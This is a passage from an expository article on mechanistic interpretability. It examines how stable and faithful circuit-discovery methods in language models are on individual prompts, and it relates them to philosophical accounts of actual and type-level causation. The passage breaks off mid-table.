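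An estimate from a limited number of samples has no such guarantee, because sampling can miss a rare witness. Suppose a head's role shows only if we freeze eight particular backups and leave one later head free to pass its signal on. A sampler that freezes each component with probability one half will make a suitable choice once in 512 tries on average. In the team's benchmark, freezing more variables never stopped a working choice from working, so they could restrict the search to small sets with little loss of accuracy. In a transformer, freezing more components can stop a choice from working. Here, freezing the later head that carries the signal would make the dependence disappear.

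## How much patching effects vary between prompts

If a component had nearly the same effect on every prompt, the average would be a good estimate of its effect on any one of them, and there would be little reason to test runs individually. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effects vary in GPT-2 small, whose computation graph has 32,491 edges. They patched each edge on each prompt and recorded the exact effect before any averaging. The standard deviation of an edge's effects was often about half their mean.

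The paper is inconsistent about which task this result comes from. The main text gives indirect object identification as the only task, but the plot's caption names the greater-than task, in which the model completes a date with a later year. The appendix has a similar plot for indirect object identification, and the limitations section lists both tasks. Most likely the team ran both, and the value of one half comes from the greater-than plot. Either way, the result covers one small model on sentences built from templates, and effects could well vary more in ordinary text.

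In the invented example with four heads, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0 for head A, which acts equally on every prompt, and 2 for head B, which acts on two prompts in ten. An edge with a ratio of one half is closer to A. If an edge's mean effect is *k* standard deviations above zero, Cantelli's inequality implies that the edge has no effect or works against the answer on at most 1 / (1 + *k*²) of the prompts. A ratio of one half means *k* is 2, so the effect has the same sign as the average on at least four prompts in five.

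The average is a worse guide to the size of an edge's effect on a single prompt. Suppose the model's answer leads the alternative by 1.2 on every prompt, and patching an edge reduces that lead by an amount that is normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average reduction is too small to flip an answer, but patching the edge would flip about a third of them.

### Real differences, approximation error and sampling noise

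Méloux and colleagues also scored the edges by attribution patching, a gradient method that avoids a separate run for each component. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The estimates were generally smaller than the exact effects and varied less in absolute terms, but the ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the mean shrank more than the standard deviation did. For example, if the exact effects had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimates had 0.2 and 0.3, the ratio would triple. Méloux and colleagues instead attribute the increase to noise from the approximation.

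Using more prompts reduces the sampling noise in the average patching effect, but not the variation in effects between prompts. The mean over *n* prompts has a standard error of σ / √*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt effects. If σ is half the mean, the standard error is 5 percent of the mean with 100 prompts and 1 percent with 2,500.

For a token-level claim, the variation in the exact effects matters because it limits what we can infer from the average about the run in question. Approximation error disappears if the researcher patches the component on that run, and sampling noise doesn't arise because there is no average to estimate. Studies of circuit stability usually measure a mixture of variation in the exact effects, approximation error and sampling noise.

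### Circuits rediscovered from new samples

Small errors in the averages can produce quite different circuits, because a cutoff decides whether each edge is included. Two edges with nearly equal averages may swap ranks when the prompts change, although neither average has moved much.

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and used each one to search for a circuit with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The mean was 0.561, roughly the score of two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the mean was 0.799, or about 18 shared edges out of 20.

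The two averages cover different combinations of model and task. The resampling average covers eight, including subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit is a single edge and the index is trivially 1. The paraphrasing average covers five, none of which involve subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations with both measurements, the means are about 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

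Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts in the resampling experiment and 16 percent in the paraphrasing experiment. It is odd that redrawing the same prompts would change a circuit more than rewording them, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the wording. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rewording is harmless.

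Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Their alternative multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation over the same small step, which matters when the activation changes unevenly between the two inputs. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much under the new method as under EAP-IG. Both methods used the same model and prompts, so the extra disagreement under EAP-IG came from its estimates.

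Rewording was a bigger problem in Wu and colleagues' experiments. When they extracted a separate circuit for each subject-verb sentence in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, patching a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one sentence shifted the model towards singular verbs on another. Circuits for the other two tasks also depended on the template. This is compatible with the stable circuits that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, because a circuit averaged over many templates may stay the same while the circuits for single sentences differ.

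Other recent papers report a wide range of overlaps. *CircuitSteer* (2026) and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compare edges across different draws of examples, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares whole components across three random seeds.

| Source | What changed | Unit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Bootstrap sample | Edges | 0.56 on average |
| Méloux and colleagues | Wording of the prompts | Edges | 0.80 on average |
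| *CircuitSteer* | Draw of examples | Edges | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | Draw of examples | Edges | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| *CircuitKIT* | Random seed | Components | 0.80 to 0.92 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Even the lower values are far above chance, since two random sets of 20 edges out of 32,491 would almost never share one. Only a small minority of edges appear in some circuits but not others. When the team varied both the data and the method on the greater-than task, only 464 edges appeared in at least one of the 330 circuits, and the edge from head 9.9 to the output appeared in 84 percent of the circuits.

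A circuit that is stable under resampling can still describe few of the prompts. If head B has an effect on only a fifth of the prompts in a large dataset, nearly every resample will give B an average close to 0.5, so B will almost always enter the circuit even though it does nothing on the other four fifths. Resampling tests whether another researcher would get a similar average, not whether the effects are similar across prompts.

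Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun ranked over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B by their scores on each subtask, then compared the rankings between subtasks. If a rank correlation of 0.6 counts as a match, the subtasks form about five clusters, and problems whose first number is longer fall in different clusters from those whose second number is longer. With a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks form a single cluster. The model's accuracy also differed with the order of the operands, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Each ranking is still an average over a subtask, so the rankings don't show differences between two problems with the same numbers of digits.

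### The same components but different neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits from individual examples. They used six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. They then measured the share of each circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. The median share over models and tasks was 88.6 percent, but it was only 3.9 percent when they repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

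The high figure for components doesn't rule out large variation in their effects, because being in the top 10 percent depends on rank. An MLP block could lower the score by 0.5 on one prompt and by 3 on another and be in the top 10 percent both times.

In some models, reuse is high partly because each circuit includes most of the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. On indirect object identification, an example's circuit contains 24 components, of which 22 on average are MLP blocks. If those 22 had been chosen at random for each example, every block would have appeared in about 85 percent of the examples, and reuse would have been about 92 percent. This doesn't explain the reuse in Llama-3.2-3B, where only 4 percent of the components are MLP blocks and heads make up 65 percent of the circuit shared across examples of the same task. Under a stricter threshold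 that counts only components appearing in every example, reuse drops to an average of 38.5 percent of a circuit.

Blocks and neurons can differ in this way because each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so a block can matter on every prompt while working through different neurons each time. Whether two answers had the same cause therefore depends on the unit, just as what counts as a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition depends on the choice of variables. Two people who agree on everything the network did may still disagree about whether both runs had the same cause, if one treats blocks as variables and the other treats neurons as variables.

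Larger units also give less informative explanations. Li and Subramani set a task's shared components to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing the components shared by another task. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points for blocks and 29.4 for neurons. Many of the recurring blocks seem to be needed for almost anything the model does, so naming one as a cause of "Mary" may be correct but explains little, like citing oxygen as a cause of a forest fire.

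Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features in place of neurons. On indirect object identification, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing each example's own top 10 percent of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The comparison is uneven because each example's top 10 percent contains more than 1,000 features, compared with 256 shared ones. Still, looking only at the shared features would have missed whatever selects the name.

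All of these rankings are approximate, and they differ depending on the method used. Li and Subramani also scored the components by relevance patching, which changes the rules for computing the gradient. On the same example, the rankings from EAP-IG and relevance patching had a mean correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Some of the difference between methods may arise because they estimate different effects, since Li and Subramani's version of relevance patching approximates denoising and takes its gradient only on the corrupted input. Even so, a ranking from either method is a poor substitute for patching the component on the run being explained.

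### Circuits that fail on particular prompts

Evidence that an average can conceal failures on single prompts dates from 2024, when Miller and colleagues reported extreme outliers. To test whether the averaged circuit simply suited some prompts better than others, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for every example. The scores still varied widely.

They trace the extreme values to the way the score divides by the model's own behaviour:

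unfaithfulness = |1 − *Q*(circuit) / *Q*(model)|

*Q* is how far the metric moves between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A very small *Q* for the model inflates the score, as the lead of 0.1 did in the earlier percentage example. On one subject-verb sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. The worst scores occurred when the model's *Q* was close to zero, where the absolute error was usually smaller. Wu and colleagues therefore call this variation largely benign.

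That is reasonable for scores but less so for answers. If the model prefers the right answer on both prompts, a small *Q* means that it does so by a small margin on each, so even a small error can change which answer it prefers.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, avoided the division by comparing the full output distributions of model and circuit using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For each of three published circuits, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64.

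In the worst case, the clean sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the corrupted one was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. The full model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". Their top predictions differed in eight of the ten worst pairs. Six of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. If so, those parts would behave like head B. However, five of the ten pairs used the same corrupted sentence, so the failures depend on both the replacement values and the clean sentence.

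Mixing sentences freely is a harsh test because the corrupted prompt may mention a different place and object. When the paired prompts differed only in the names, the circuit did better on average, but its worst case was 15.47 standard deviations from the mean. The circuit for the greater-than task did much better, and its top answer matched the model's in all of its ten worst cases.

Replacing everything outside the circuit with corrupted values changed the answer from "Tiffany" to "them". Some set of edges outside the circuit was therefore an actual cause of "Tiffany" on that run, if we take the corrupted values as the permitted alternatives. The experiment doesn't identify which edges. In the bootstrap experiment by Méloux and colleagues, circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small also gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 11 percent of prompts.

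### From scores to actual causes

None of these studies measured how often a given component meets Halpern and Pearl's conditions. Méloux and colleagues recorded how much each edge changed a score. Li and Subramani counted right and wrong answers, but only after removing whole circuits, and they reported accuracy over 200 prompts.

Patching a component can produce a large score without changing the model's answer, so the top-ranked component on a prompt need not be an actual cause. Masking can also give an actual cause a score of zero. Gradient-based rankings are computed without changing each component and checking the answer.

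The exact effects that Méloux and colleagues computed could be used to count, without any new runs, some of the prompts on which each edge was an actual cause. Their metric for indirect object identification is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. If the model got a prompt right and patching an edge lowered this difference by more than the right name's lead, the patch put the wrong name ahead. The edge was then a but-for cause of the answer, and therefore an actual cause. Dividing the number of such prompts by the number the model got right would give a lower bound on the share of those prompts where the edge was an actual cause. The true share could be higher because this count leaves out flips to a third word, causes that appear only when other edges are frozen, and edges that flip the answer only together.

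## Methods that trace a circuit for one prompt

Some recent methods trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over a dataset. Such a circuit can include components that don't meet Halpern and Pearl's conditions for being actual causes of the model's answer on that prompt, and it can omit components that do.

### What makes a head attend to a word

Head 9.9 can copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence about the apple only by attending from the last word back to "Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that identifies the earlier components whose output made the head attend to "Mary". It needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

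A head scores each position it could attend to, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The score is

score = *a*ᵀ Ω *b*

Here *a* is the residual stream at the position the head attends from, *b* is the stream at the position it might attend to, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which comes from its trained weights. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions *u* and *v*, each pair with a strength σ, so that

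score = σ₁(*a* · *u*₁)(*b* · *v*₁) + σ₂(*a* · *u*₂)(*b* · *v*₂) + …

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Because the stream is a running sum, each term splits further into the amounts that individual earlier components wrote. Franco and colleagues treat what one component wrote along one direction as a candidate signal. ACC++ takes three steps to explain why a head attends to a position.

1. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Positions compete for attention, so a signal that raises every position's score equally gets no credit.
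2. Remove the signal with the highest estimate, recompute the weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold.
3. Record the removed signals as edges of the circuit, move to the heads that wrote them, and start again.

The search begins at the components that contribute directly to the right answer. The threshold for attention weights is 2.5 / *n*, where *n* is the number of positions the head can attend to. The last word of the apple sentence is its 14th text token, so evenly spread attention would give each position 7 percent, and the threshold is 18 percent. Franco and colleagues chose 2.5 because it roughly separates ordinary attention weights from unusually large ones in the models they tested.

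### Different circuits for the same task

To see how much circuits differ within one task, Franco and colleagues built 3,000 indirect object prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders, with 100 examples of each combination. They traced circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by overlap.

The table gives the average distance between circuits for prompts of the same kind, divided by the average distance between circuits for any two prompts. A value of 1 means that circuits for prompts of the same kind are, on average, no more alike than circuits for any two prompts.

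| Model | What the clusters mostly followed | Same name order | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | Wording | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither clearly | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Most of these values are close to 1. In GPT-2 small, they imply that circuits are only about 6 percent farther apart for prompts with different name orders than for prompts with the same order. The difference for wording is about 7 percent, so wording seems to matter about as much as name order in this model, even though the clusters follow name order. Most of the difference between two prompts' circuits comes from something else. Part of it may come from the method, since a tiny change in an attention weight can determine whether another signal enters the circuit.

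The traces also show that one head can do the same job using different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the indirect object comes first, as Mary does in the apple sentence, head 9.9 instead relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

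A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B passed a test of whether their description fitted better than chance. The comparison also uses only one representative circuit for each name order. If the comparison is right, head 9.9 could be an actual cause of the answer on both kinds of prompt, while the causes of its attention differ between them.

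### Dependence that does not carry through

Each edge in an ACC++ circuit comes from the counterfactual claim that, in this run, a head's attention would fall below the threshold if the selected signals were missing from its input. The outcome in that counterfactual is an attention weight, but we want to explain the model's answer.

Suppose head 9.9 gives "Mary" 60 percent of its attention and contributes 3 to that name's lead of 4 over "John". Removing one signal cuts the attention to 15 percent, so the method adds the signal to the circuit. If the head's contribution shrinks in proportion, it falls to 0.75 and the lead falls to 1.75, so the model still answers "Mary". The answer does depend on the head, though. If the head copies "John" on a corrupted prompt and contributes −3, patching in that value changes the lead to −2.

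So the attention depends on the signal, and the answer depends on the head, but the answer does not depend on the signal. Losing the signal only weakens the head, while flipping the answer requires the head to push towards "John". An ACC++ circuit can chain several such links, and dependence can be lost at any of them.

Dependence can also fail to be transitive because an earlier component affects the answer by a second route, as the boulder does in Mueller's example. An earlier head might write the signal that makes a later head attend to "Mary" and also write something that lowers Mary's logit. Patching the whole earlier head changes both, while ACC++, when explaining the later head, removes the signal only from that head's input.

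Franco and colleagues also found that removing groups of signals changed the model's performance on the task much more than removing random signals did. This supports the type-level claim that such signals matter for the task, but not a claim about any particular prompt.

To test a token-level claim, a researcher would remove the signals from the head's input on that prompt, let everything downstream recompute, and check whether the answer changes. If removing one signal flips the answer, that signal is an actual cause in a causal model whose variables are the signals. If flipping the answer takes removing several signals, the set contains a cause. If the answer stays the same, the researcher can freeze possible backup heads and try again, as in the single-input patching procedure. Removing a signal sets it to zero, so it would also be worth trying the value it has on a corrupted prompt.

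### Circuits that reproduce one answer

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, start from the answer. They look for a small set of edges that reproduces the model's output on one prompt while every other edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt. They score the result by

NDF = 1 − min( |*L*(model) − *L*(circuit)| / |*L*(model) − *L*(corrupted)| , 1 )

NDF stands for normalized deviation faithfulness. *L* is the logit difference, measured for the full model on the clean prompt, the circuit on the clean prompt, and the full model on the corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model exactly, and a score of 0 means its error is at least as large as the change caused by corrupting the whole prompt.

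The usual score is the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that the circuit recovers. It is unreliable on single prompts, where it can fall below 0 or above 1. It was −1.57 on one marketing question and 2.15 on another. NDF scores both circuits 0.

A circuit with a high NDF can still give a different answer from the model. For multiple-choice questions, *L* is the right option's logit minus the average logit of the three wrong options. Suppose the model's logits are 3 for the right option and 1 for each wrong one, while the circuit's are 3 for the right option and 4, −1 and 0 for the wrong ones. *L* is 2 in both cases, so NDF is 1, but the circuit's highest logit is for a wrong option.

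Wu and Barez first ranked edges by EAP-IG scores from the single prompt, which worked poorly. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges recovered less than half of the model's performance on each prompt. But a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes reproduced the answer to the original prompt much better, and their method, best-of-N sampling, uses this finding.

1. Write up to nine paraphrases of the prompt.
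2. Score the edges separately on the prompt and on each paraphrase, and build a circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores.
3. Run every circuit on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

"Paraphrase" has a loose meaning here. For indirect object identification, the paraphrases are nine other prompts from the dataset, with different names. For arithmetic, they are the same numbers in a different order. For the multiple-choice tests, GPT-4o reworded the questions.

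Wu and Barez tested the method on 1,000 indirect object prompts, 500 additions, 500 multiplications, the 1,172 science questions of the ARC Challenge test, and nine subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for everything except indirect object identification. On every task, the method did better than scoring edges on the prompt alone and better than averaging the scores over the paraphrases. On MMLU, circuits of 5,000 edges, 1.3 percent of the total, reached an average NDF of 0.6, while scoring on the prompt alone took about 200,000 edges to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 edges gave an average NDF of 0.4.

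Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that measures success favours lucky matches. Wu and Barez checked this on MMLU's astronomy questions by taking the best of ten random circuits. NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck alone doesn't explain the small circuits' success. But the circuits found from a prompt and its paraphrases have an average Jaccard index of only about 0.3, which means two circuits of 500 edges would share about 230. If several of them reproduce the answer, we can't use that to pick one as the explanation.

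### A sufficient subgraph and an actual cause

A query circuit is sufficient for the answer if it produces that answer when everything outside it is corrupted. Running the circuit this way means denoising all its edges together, so it has the same problems as denoising.

Suppose a circuit in the two-head model leaves out the main head but includes the backup and the edges that bring it the name. The backup switches on and restores the full logit difference, so the circuit has a perfect NDF of 1, even though the backup contributed nothing on the clean run.

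When both heads are active and each contributes 3, a circuit with only one of them still gives the right answer. Its logit difference is 2, compared with 5 for the full model and −1 for the corrupted run, so its NDF is 0.5. A researcher who wanted the smallest circuit with the right answer would drop one head, even though both are parts of the cause under the modified definition.

Conversely, an actual cause needn't be sufficient. The head that copies "Nobel" in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit is one example.

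In a second test, which comes closer to the but-for test, Wu and Barez corrupted the query circuit's edges and left the rest of the model clean. NDF was low, which they take as evidence that the circuits are necessary. However, it was low for every method they compared, including those whose circuits reproduced the answer badly, so the test doesn't separate good circuits from poor ones. NDF also penalises a logit difference that is too high as much as one that is too low, so a low value doesn't imply that the answer changed.

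They did find that circuits with higher NDF contain features with larger effects. On 32 prompts such as "The doctor said that", the probabilities GPT-2 small assigned to "he" and "she" differed by 0.54 on average. Zeroing the gender-related features in the best of ten circuits for each prompt reduced this gap by an average of 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuit, so most of the gap remained in both cases.

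To turn a query circuit into a token-level claim, the researcher has to run the second test with the answer as the outcome. If the corrupted values are the permitted alternatives and corrupting the circuit's edges flips the answer, the circuit contains an actual cause. With 5,000 edges, this result is not very informative. The researcher can shrink the set by restoring one edge at a time to its clean value and leaving it restored if the answer stays flipped. One pass takes 5,000 runs, and further passes may remove more edges. As at step 5 of the single-input procedure, the remaining set could still contain a smaller cause.

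The corrupted prompt determines what such a claim would explain. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez kept the options and replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". A flipped answer would show why the model chose option A when asked the original question rather than this generic one.

### Graphs of features

Heads and edges are coarse units, and identifying one may not explain much. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built graphs of features instead. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only a small share of the features are active at once.

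Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement model local. They add correction terms, called error nodes, that supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong on that prompt, and they freeze the attention patterns at their original values. They also freeze the factors that rescale the stream before each layer reads it. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effects between its features are linear:

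edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the team prunes it. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also operates. By the team's own rough judgement, the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

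An exact match on one prompt doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. They could still respond differently to changes, and causal claims are about the effects of changes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

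Freezing attention leaves out part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sally". The graph links the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended there because that name followed "Aunt". A graph for the apple sentence would probably have the same gap, linking "Mary" to "Mary" without explaining why the model didn't copy "John". ACC++ addresses this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

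The graphs also omit inactive features unless a researcher adds them by hand. A feature that would have taken over if another had failed is inactive on the clean run, like the backup in the two-head model. The researcher therefore can't tell from the graph which features to freeze.

### Testing a graph in the original model

Both Anthropic papers use a graph to form hypotheses, then test them by intervening on the original model. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California found on a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for a final digit of 6 while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and it answered 98 instead of 95. Each intervention changed one answer on one prompt, which is much closer to Halpern and Pearl's test than the graph is.

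In their intervention experiments, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their clean values. Within the layers they patched, they also prevented knock-on effects on other MLP outputs. The modified definition allows this freezing, so a flip can still show that the set of features contains an actual cause, with the frozen values as the witness. It doesn't show that the answer would have changed if attention had been free to respond.

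The replacement values are harder to defend. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its clean value, but the transcoder's features are never negative on a real prompt. Anyone who permits only naturally occurring values would have to reject these tests. The California features are easier to defend because they are active on a real prompt, although some of the other swaps needed unusually strong activations to change the answer.

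A stricter test would give both the Texas and the California features the values they have on the Oakland prompt, let attention and all later layers recompute, and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". If it did, this set of feature values would contain a but-for cause of the model answering Austin rather than Sacramento. The researcher could then try smaller sets to find which features were needed. If the answer changed to "Sacramento" only with attention frozen, the researcher would have to include that contingency in the causal claim.

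Outsiders can't use this method on Claude because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, but they can use it on open models. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and lets users set features to chosen values. Neuronpedia has published replications by researchers from several organisations.

Even a successful test result is about features, which depend on how researchers trained the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features. Researchers who train different transcoders may therefore name different causes for the same answer.

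## From single-input findings to general claims

Suppose a researcher has tested one head on hundreds of prompts, knows on which of them it caused the answer, and now wants to make a claim about the task as a whole. How the findings on individual prompts bear on that general claim depends partly on how type causation relates to token causation, which philosophers dispute.

### How type claims relate to token claims

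On one account, type claims generalise over token claims, so "smoking causes cancer" means that individual histories of smoking generally cause individual cancers. Hausman (2010) argues for this in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, on the grounds that causes and effects are events. A property such as being a smoker isn't an event, so it can't cause anything. Either properties stand in a second kind of causal relation, or claims about them are true because of what particular events caused. Hausman holds that particular events make these claims true.

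Such a generalisation can be true without covering most cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with "mosquitos carry the West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitoes don't. In the invented example of four heads, "head B causes right answers on this task" could be true in the same way, since B decides two answers out of ten, but a reader couldn't work out that proportion from the sentence. An averaged patching effect fits this account well because it summarises what happened on single runs.

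Hume, Mill and others held that causal claims about single cases depend on general ones. When a smoker develops cancer, the case itself contains only one thing following another. For Hume, the smoking is a cause because things of the first kind are constantly followed by things of the second. But some token causes seem to have no regularity behind them. In Michael Scriven's example, you reach for your cigarettes, knock over an ink bottle and stain the carpet, although reaching for cigarettes doesn't generally cause carpet stains. In Deborah Rosen's example, a golfer hits a ball into a tree and it bounces into the hole.

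A head could behave like the golf ball. Suppose it copies the wrong name on nearly every prompt, so its averaged effect is negative, but on one sentence it copies "Mary" and changes the answer to "Mary". The head is a but-for cause of that answer. Causal claims about a single run still depend on something general, the network's weights, which supply the same equations for every prompt, but they don't require the head to have a similar effect on other prompts.

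Sober and Eells treat type-level and token causation as distinct. In *Two Concepts of Cause* (1984), Elliott Sober describes type-level causation, which he calls property causation, as a factor raising the probability of its effects within background contexts in a population. Token causation concerns actual physical connections between particular events. In *Token-level probabilistic causation* (2009), a chapter of the 1991 book *Probabilistic Causality*, Ellery Eells restricts token causation to events that really occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time*, Eells thought token causation was independent of general causation and gave it a separate theory. One of his arguments is that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death even though nobody has ever drunk one, so the type-level claim is true without any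 actual deaths to summarise.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are like the plutonium case. They supply the name when the name movers fail, but the name movers might never fail on an ordinary prompt, and then the backup heads would never do so in an unpatched run. Someone who thinks type claims generalise over token claims can reply that they generalise over possible cases too. That reply is easier to accept for a network than for plutonium, because a researcher can disable the name movers and produce the missing cases.

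Sober and Eells also disagree about how consistently a type-level cause must raise the probability of its effect. Eells requires it to do so in every background context, while Sober requires it to do so in at least one and to lower the probability in none. If we treat each prompt as a context and a higher logit difference as a higher probability, head A in the invented example passes both tests, head B passes only Sober's, and head C fails both. A and B have the same averaged effect, so a paper that reports a mean and concludes that a head "matters for the task" leaves unclear which of these claims it is making.

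### Counting the runs on which a component was a cause

One way to make the general claim explicit is to count single-input findings. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, part of an online collection of tests for interpretability claims, proposes an instrument that would check Halpern and Pearl's three conditions for each component on each input. The instrument would then report how often each component was an actual cause and group inputs with similar causes.

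A count of this kind would tell heads A and B apart. The proposal reads the frequencies as follows.

| Result | Proposed reading |
|---|---|
| A cause on more than 80 percent of inputs | The component is always at work |
| A cause on 20 to 50 percent | The circuit engages selectively |
| A cause only under particular contingencies | Other components mask its effect |
| Few causes on each input | A small number of components do the work |

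In May 2026 the instrument was still a stub. The documentation gave a command for running it on 40 indirect object prompts, but nobody had written the script, so there were no results yet.

The planned search for contingencies would start with every other component ablated and restore them step by step until the answer depends on the candidate. This suits Halpern and Pearl's original definition better than the modified one, which allows other components to be held only at their clean-run values. The plan also omits the original definition's further check, so an early head that only feeds an inactive backup would count as a cause. To test the modified definition, the script would have to start from the clean run and freeze components at their values there.

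A frequency depends on the choice of prompts just as a mean does, and 40 prompts is a small sample. If a component were a cause on 32 of them (80 percent), the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 65 to 90 percent. Counting also requires a rule for components that are only part of a cause. Most frequencies would be lower bounds, because a limited search can miss a contingency that would show the component to be a cause.

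### One circuit that holds two mechanisms

Another way to reach a general claim is to group prompts before averaging, as Rai and colleagues did. They first mixed two tasks on purpose to see what goes wrong without grouping. Their four tasks were indirect object identification, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list) and entity binding, where a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the contents of one box. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

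For each pair of tasks, they extracted one circuit from 600 examples of the first task, one from 600 examples of the second, and one from 300 examples of each. Every circuit kept the top 5 percent of edges. A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything corrupted. These are the scores for addition and entity binding in Llama.

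| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
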